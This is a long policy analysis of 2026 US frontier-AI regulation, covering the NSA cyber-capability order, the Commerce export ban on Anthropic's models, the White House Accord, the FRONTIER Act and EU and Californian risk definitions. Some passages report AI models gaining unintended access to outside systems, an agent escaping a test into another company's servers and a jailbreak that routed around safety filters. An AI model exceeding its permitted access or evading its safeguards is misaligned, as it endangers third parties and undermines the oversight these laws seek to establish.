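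The White House first considered a stricter approach. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible executive order under which models with major security implications would be released to the public only "after they've been proven safe". This would have been close to a licensing system, which the administration had never explored. Less than a year earlier, its AI Action Plan had criticised Biden's much milder executive order.

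Trump was due to sign a voluntary version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. The only other notable difference BGR found is that agencies must now consult the head of NIST through the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who was once Vice President Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger dispute, because Trump signed practically the same document. That seems right about the definition, since the industry's objections shortened the government's access but apparently didn't change which models it could ask for.

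### Section 3 of the order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to build the new regime: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

Under section 3(a), they had to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers only to the choice of threshold, but the law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as also giving the director the final decision on individual models. That is probably the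 intended meaning, since the order assigns that decision to nobody else.

Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. For example, if a company planned to give a covered model to banks and power companies on 1 October, government experts could examine it from 1 September. The order sets no interval between the release to partners and a public release.

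Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only section 3, so agencies can still use powers they have under other laws, as happened with Anthropic ten days later. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected standards of care. A developer that stayed out might have to explain in court why it declined a review that its rivals accepted.

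Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. The designation has some commercial value, because Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A small hospital may need a model that worries the NSA to check its own software. In the EU, by contrast, designating a model as a systemic risk only adds to its provider's duties.

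### A test of capability alone

The new category has little in common with the one in Biden's 2023 order.

| | Dual-use foundation model, 2023 | Covered frontier model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, as examples | Cyber capabilities only |
| Size | At least tens of billions of parameters, with an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations | No minimum |
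| Deaths or damage | No minimum | No minimum |
| Criteria | Public | Classified |
| Developer's duty | Report to the Commerce Department | None |

The order sets no compute threshold, so the NSA can designate small models. A coding model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations might be able to break into hospital networks, yet it would fall below the states' threshold of 10^26. The order therefore addresses Governor Newsom's objection to laws based on size, but only for cyberattacks. The disadvantage is that nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone tests it, whereas a developer can calculate training compute in advance.

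The order also avoids the guesswork in California's definition, which requires a developer to predict how much harm an attack could do. NSA testers can directly measure what a model does, perhaps by counting the flaws it finds in a well-defended system. But capability is only part of the risk, because two models with the same score pose very different dangers if one refuses most hacking requests and anyone can download and modify the other. The order does not specify whether the benchmark takes safeguards into account.

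The order has no test for CBRN risks or loss of control. A chatbot trained with 10^27 operations might be able to coach a novice through making a nerve agent but write poor attack code. A large developer in California or a signatory of the EU's Code would have to assess that danger, but the NSA would have no reason to designate the model. Section 4 mentions AI agents only where it directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. If an agent breaks in without a person's instruction, prosecutors may have no obvious defendant.

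The administration has not explained why it chose cyber capabilities alone. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers only to new "cyber and national security considerations". Mythos is the most likely reason, because it had demonstrated a cyber danger and federal policy had favoured "demonstrable risks" since 2025. Officials could also leave chemical and biological testing to CAISI.

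### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI reached its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while the White House was considering the order. According to CSIS, the tests take place before public release and cover frontier capabilities and their national security implications. That description could include a model's ability to help with pathogens, and perhaps its autonomy, but it does not commit CAISI or the companies to testing for either.

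CAISI has little influence over the NSA's regime. The order does not mention it, and the agencies designing the benchmark need only consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Since April it had lost two directors, one within days of his appointment, and the head of NIST was also running it. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

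By November, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hoped this would bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

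### The export directive of 12 June

The federal government took only one compulsory measure in this period, under export law. In early June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with filters that blocked many questions about cybersecurity and biology. Invited organisations could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of those safeguards. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad. The ban covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

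Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This argument measures uplift against a baseline of rival models. California's law rejects that baseline for dangerous information, but the federal government had not published any baseline.

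The legal grounds in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter were different again. The letter cited an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence end use", and officials feared users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not mention cybersecurity, Gizmodo reported. It was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

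The United States is not known to have used export controls against a particular frontier model before, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick extended laws on technology transfer to the mere use of a model. Fable's users receive answers but not the model's weights, so it is debatable whether Anthropic has exported the model.

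An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also called the choice of rule odd, because the section Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. His ban applied to every foreigner, including civilians from allied countries such as Canada. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process for controls on emerging technologies.

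Commerce lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", while the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed the decision to additional safeguards. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks.

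After this, developers had good reason to doubt that the regime was fully voluntary. Any company that declines early testing now knows that Commerce has taken a rival's models off the market in one evening. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners during the ban. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

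The dispute also showed how much the federal use of "national security" can vary. In March, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on national-security grounds after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. By June, the federal government was applying the term to a jailbreak and the possible use of a chatbot by foreign spies. California, by contrast, gives developers a list of the harms it considers catastrophic.

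### The confidential framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework around the beginning of August. The official who confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details of its contents, and the framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

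The White House did not respond to CBS News's requests for comment, but there are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Attackers could learn from a published test which hacking skills the NSA considers most dangerous, and some of the test problems might involve unpatched flaws. Developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold.

The case for secrecy covers only part of the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the arrangements with developers. Hackers would gain little from knowing how long officials keep a model or how a bank qualifies as a trusted partner. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. His argument fits the export directive better than a voluntary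 scheme, which depends more on agreement than on legal interpretation.

A better argument for publication is that secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the scheme works. If criminals used a newly released model to shut down a city's hospitals, the public might never learn whether the NSA had tested the model, missed the danger, or issued a warning that the developer ignored. Secrecy also makes planning harder for developers. They can ask the government about a particular model, but Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether it will qualify. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a cruder test, but it is public. Ropes & Gray also notes that foreign developers may hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency.

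The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. As a compromise, it suggests that research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department could check the evaluations, and that NIST could publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time and money, but it would provide some independent scrutiny without revealing the test. The public would still not know which models the government had reviewed.

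### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord brought chemical and biological risks back into a White House document. By then, several companies had disclosed that their models had gained unintended access to outside systems. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, although researchers usually use it only for systems far more capable than people. An order he signed the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of the term, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

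Each company committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The controls must monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The wording on risks, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, requires the companies to monitor "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

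Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are the same three risks that CAISI's 2025 mandate names. The clause on unintended hacking is new, and comes closer to describing loss of control than the Trump administration's earlier lists of dangers did. It would cover an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. A model that lied to its developers but did no hacking would fall under the Accord only if "alignment" includes honesty, which the quoted text does not specify. The quoted text also omits nuclear and radiological weapons, although "areas like" allows for additions.

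The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies' auditors could therefore test for very different biological dangers, and both companies could claim to have kept their promise.

On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes Clayton's remit as including "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", which could cover anything from a pathogen to bank fraud. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for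 Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing an intelligence chief framed model safety as a matter for executive secrecy, overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Officials and the signatories met on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Unless the government intervenes, the developers will largely decide what counts as adequate control of a biological or chemical risk.

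## June to December 2026: competing definitions in Congress

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed several binding replacements for the federal government's voluntary regime, but none had become law by December. The most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's statute. The proposals differ less over that definition than over who could stop a dangerous model and whether states could keep their own rules.

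### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his voluntary order on cyber capabilities. The 269-page discussion draft covered everything from teacher training to safety rules for the largest models, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Trahan's office described this in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) as raising leading state laws to nationwide standards, so the draft probably used the states' list of dangers and their threshold of harm. The draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis, according to DLA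 Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors split it. They introduced the safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to a press release on Capitol Releases, although he wanted some flaws fixed. The bill is not law, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee had not held a hearing on it by mid-September.

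### Catastrophic risk in H.R. 9925

The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to" over 50 people. More than $1 billion in property damage also meets the threshold. As in the state laws, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

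- gives help that is "not publicly available" with a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon"
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The bill's main addition is "cyber weapon". California counts a cyberattack only if the model acts largely on its own. If a criminal gang used a model to write malware, directing it at every step, and the malware did $3 billion of damage to a payment network, the attack would probably fall outside California's definition but inside the federal one. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", so a court might have to decide whether ordinary ransomware qualifies. Anthropic's Mythos model probably prompted the addition. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the model's hacking abilities had motivated her to support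 the June draft.

The federal bill may also narrow the definition by requiring help with a weapon to be unavailable to the public, rather than "expert-level" as in California. A developer could argue that its model's advice on nerve agents is publicly available because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. The bill keeps California's rule that other foundation models do not count as public sources, but only in a separate exclusion for information. It is unclear whether a court would also apply that rule to "assistance".

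### Which developers the bill covers

The bill uses the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces their revenue test. To count as "large", a developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI development spending would therefore have the fuller duties under the federal bill but only the basic ones in California, where the revenue threshold is $500 million a year.

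A developer counts as "very large" if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these levels as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

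For example, a model with a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people would cause 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths. If the model were also expected to save 1,000 lives through new medicines, a simple comparison would favour keeping it in use. But the bill does not specify whether comparing averages is enough, or how to weigh deaths against commercial benefits. The EU's Code lets each provider set its own limit on risk, whereas the federal bill would set one standard for the largest companies but leave most of its content to regulators and the verification organisations.

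A new under secretary at the Commerce Department could raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a developer learned to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a smaller model without new legislation.

### Who could stop a model

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Violations would carry penalties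 of up to $10 million a day.

The bill's "imminent" condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a risk of future harm. If a newly released model could help a novice make a pathogen, the risk would arguably be present from the day of release, even if no attack was likely for years.

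Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised the government for using legally doubtful powers that were never designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. But section 8 might not have prevented the June export directive against Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, which is not on the bill's list of dangers. Anthropic could have argued that the real reason was a catastrophic cyber risk, but it would have had to persuade a court.

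Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing a product. It would apply to the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published the bill's text or a minimum level of harm, and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. The only dangers Cruz named publicly were biological and nuclear threats.

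News outlets reported in November that Anthropic had drafted its own bill, which would let a court halt a model over a near-term biological, cyber or loss-of-control danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would become involved only after the Commerce Secretary had acted, and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's approach would better protect companies from hasty or political decisions, but a judge would have to assess technical evidence quickly while the model might still be in use.

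Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing would not count, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might therefore not cover the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which began during an internal OpenAI test. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

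| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Not law; a discussion draft that its sponsors split up | A court, by injunction | The developer's failure to comply with its duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law; under revision | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Not law; under negotiation in September | The federal government | A finding that the model is unsafe |
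| Anthropic's draft | Not law; a company's proposal | A court | A near-term biological, cyber or loss-of-control danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not law; in committee | The Homeland Security Department | A covered incident |

### Which proposals resemble EU law

The FRONTIER Act would bring American law closer to the EU's by imposing binding federal duties on developers, having outside experts assess the largest companies' safeguards, and letting the government restrict a model, as the Commission eventually can under the AI Act. Adding cyber weapons to the definition also brings it closer to the Code, which covers help for human hackers as well as autonomous attacks. The Senate's duty of care resembles, at least in outline, the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

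None of the proposals would adopt the EU's broader idea of systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act keeps a closed list and a minimum amount of harm, and omits manipulation, discrimination and fundamental rights. Anthropic's draft would cover versions of three of the Code's four mandatory risks, but not the fourth, manipulation. If the Senate bill followed Cruz's description, its list of dangers would be shorter than California's. The Kill Switch Act identifies systems by their cost and revenue, which is even further from the EU's focus on capabilities and effects.

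### The December 2025 order and federal preemption

Preemption means that a valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

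Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a theory that federal rules already override some state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to override them.

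The administration also pressured legislators directly. In February 2026, it told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", and the bill later died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the ban. Trahan's office said this would cover even a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

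The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" makes that less certain, because California could argue that the duties in its law, in force since January 2026, are not new. But the clause also bars states from enforcing such laws, which suggests the sponsors meant it to cover existing ones.

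Because the bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, states could probably still require developers to publish assessments of discrimination or election manipulation, which fall outside the definition. Section 9(b) might therefore stop California from lowering its casualty threshold but allow it to copy parts of the EU's definition.

On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill that would create a federal floor instead. It would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. California could then extend its safety framework duties to attacks with 20 casualties. But it may be hard to decide which of two laws is more protective. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours, rather than the 72 hours in the July bill, but only for incidents in which somebody dies. Trahan had not published the revised text by the end of November.

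### The arguments for and against a national rule

The technology industry argues that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also warned that inconsistent state requirements could be especially costly for small businesses and lead some services to leave certain states.

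These figures cover state AI laws of every kind, so they are weak evidence about frontier safety laws. The three state frontier laws already define catastrophic risk almost identically, so a national rule would mainly save developers from reporting the same incident to several state agencies. The White House makes a better argument for federal control. It calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This argument applies to catastrophic risks because a pathogen or cyberattack could spread across state lines.

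The states' main argument is that they can act while Congress delays. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge other state measures in court. One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

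That objection is particularly strong against the July bill, because neither the states nor the under secretary could extend its coverage to smaller models that proved dangerous. But the two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than on other subjects. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Alan Butler of EPIC would accept a common federal standard if it matched the strongest state protections.

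### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). These majorities make a federal ceiling less likely. In November, House Democrats elected Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, to their leadership. He has said he would reject a federal ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. The roundup cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, a danger the EU's Code includes under loss of control.

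Democrats still cannot pass such a law alone. Under the Senate's usual rules, they would need at least four Republicans to end debate. Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, could veto a bill that let stricter state laws stand. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.

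Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. By then, the New York and Illinois laws will be in force. Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill in the coming session.

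## Chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks compared

In December 2026 there was no federal statute, so developers were working with the definitions in the EU's Code and in California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois copied. The two texts cover much the same dangers from CBRN weapons, differing mainly in borderline cases, but they differ on whether it matters that a person was in charge of a cyberattack.

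The table takes its wording from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* and from AGORA's copy of SB 53.

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN: the model's role | "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents" | "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon |
| CBRN: stages | Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use | "creation or release" |
| CBRN: objects | "weapons or materials" | A weapon |
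| Cyber: the model's role | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Carrying out a "cyberattack" itself |
| Cyber: people's role | Any | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Link to the harm | Includes significantly lower barriers for attackers, or significantly greater impact | The developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" |
| Minimum harm | No number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

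### Weapons, materials and accidents

Suppose technicians at a chemical plant follow a model's faulty advice on storage, and the resulting leak of toxic gas seriously injures 200 people. SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, despite the number of victims, because nobody was creating or releasing a weapon. The Code would probably cover it, since its CBRN clause extends to accidents and dangerous materials.

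The Code also lists more stages than California's law. If a model helped a terrorist group find someone willing to sell it a finished weapon, the Code would count that as help with "acquisition", whereas a Californian prosecutor would have to argue that buying a weapon is part of its "creation or release". This difference probably matters less than the one over accidents, because a group that buys a weapon still has to release it and may well use the model for that too.

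The two texts also use different criteria for a model's help. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, while "lowering the barriers to entry" describes the difference it makes to an attacker. A model that answers a question about nerve agents as well as a professor could, but in terms a novice cannot follow, gives expert-level help without lowering the barriers. Explanations at the level of a first-year course can lower them by getting a novice past basic mistakes, even though the help is below expert level.

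SB 53 does not define "expert-level". The phrase could also mean help as useful as working with an expert, which would bring it close to the Code's test. The rest of the definition also brings the two tests closer, because the developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to deaths or damage, and expert answers that nobody can use do not contribute to either.

California's SB 53 is stricter than the Code about the baseline because it does not let a developer cite what a rival's chatbot already provides. The Code has no such rule. It suggests that signatories study the capabilities of other models on the market, and it waives its security requirements for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. A provider could therefore argue that earlier models had lowered the barriers and that its own adds little. If every provider argued this in turn, the barriers could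 fall a long way without any single model "significantly" lowering them.

The Code and SB 53 both put nuclear weapons in the same clause as chemical and biological ones, but nuclear risks are harder to test for because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. The Code mentions "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which testers use unclassified questions in place of secret ones. SB 53 leaves the choice of method to the developer.

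### Why human oversight separates the cyber definitions

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model itself engages in it without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, shortened this clause to "Autonomous cyberattack" in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, an issue of its AI Safety Newsletter. The Code covers models that enable attacks, and its two tests, lower barriers and greater impact, are based on the model helping a human attacker. It mentions the level of human oversight only as one of thirteen features of a model's design and setting that can add to a risk. A provider may rate an autonomous model as more dangerous, but the Code still covers attacks under close human direction.

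California's definition excludes cyberattacks that people closely supervise, however much damage they cause. It therefore excludes the most familiar kind of computer crime, in which a gang uses software as a tool. Most of the other differences between the texts are matters of degree, such as whether an attack is big enough to pass the threshold of 50 casualties or whether an answer is good enough to count as expert-level.

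Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts toward catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The law does not apply this condition to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If a person directs a model at every step, its help in making a nerve agent can still meet the definition, but its cyberattack on a power company cannot. Adding a ransom demand would not change the result, because the same condition applies to extortion and theft.

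The statute gives no reason for this condition. Legislators may have thought that human hackers have always used software, and that the new danger was a model acting with nobody in control. That would be a good reason not to hold developers responsible for every petty crime, but the $1 billion threshold already excludes petty crime. The statute's findings also suggest a wider scope, since they refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example, which naturally includes hacking by people. A court might use the findings to resolve a doubtful case, but it could hardly use them to disregard the condition.

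California's statute does not define "meaningful" or "cyberattack", so some cases will be doubtful. A criminal who names a target, leaves the model running and comes back the next day has given an instruction, but he has probably not overseen, intervened in or supervised the attack. A criminal who approves each step without understanding it is harder to classify. If his approval is not meaningful, the definition covers attacks by unskilled criminals more readily than attacks by skilled ones, who can supervise a model properly.

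SB 53's condition that a cyberattack be unsupervised matters less for the most autonomous models. The law requires large developers to assess risks, and a model that could attack a hospital network without human help poses a risk of an unsupervised attack, even if most criminals would choose to supervise it. The definition mainly misses models that make people much better hackers but cannot finish an attack by themselves. The FRONTIER Act would partly fill this gap by adding help with a "cyber weapon" to the federal definition.

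### First case: a known toxin injures ten people

In a hypothetical case, a novice with a grudge uses a model to make a known toxin, and ten people fall seriously ill but survive. No court or regulator has ruled on these facts, so the answers are an interpretation of the wording that a lawyer could dispute.

Under the Code, the provider should have assessed this kind of danger before release, however many people it might hurt. The deciding phrase is "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". The model lowered those barriers very little if the novice could easily have followed a published recipe, but it may have lowered them a great deal if he had failed repeatedly until the model corrected his errors. The number of possible victims still affects the severity estimate, so the provider could reasonably score a poison that threatens a few people lower than a contagious pathogen.

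Once the ten people are ill, the provider has a separate duty to report. The Code requires an initial report to the AI Office within 15 days if a model "directly or indirectly" led to serious harm to someone's health. If one of the ten had died, the provider would have 10 days. Both deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

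In California, the risk could count as catastrophic even with only ten injuries, because the developer had to consider what the same help could lead to. The risk would qualify if the help was "expert-level" and an attack of this kind could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It helps the developer that the toxin is known, since the exclusion for public information probably covers general textbook facts, though probably not advice on what went wrong with one man's failed batch.

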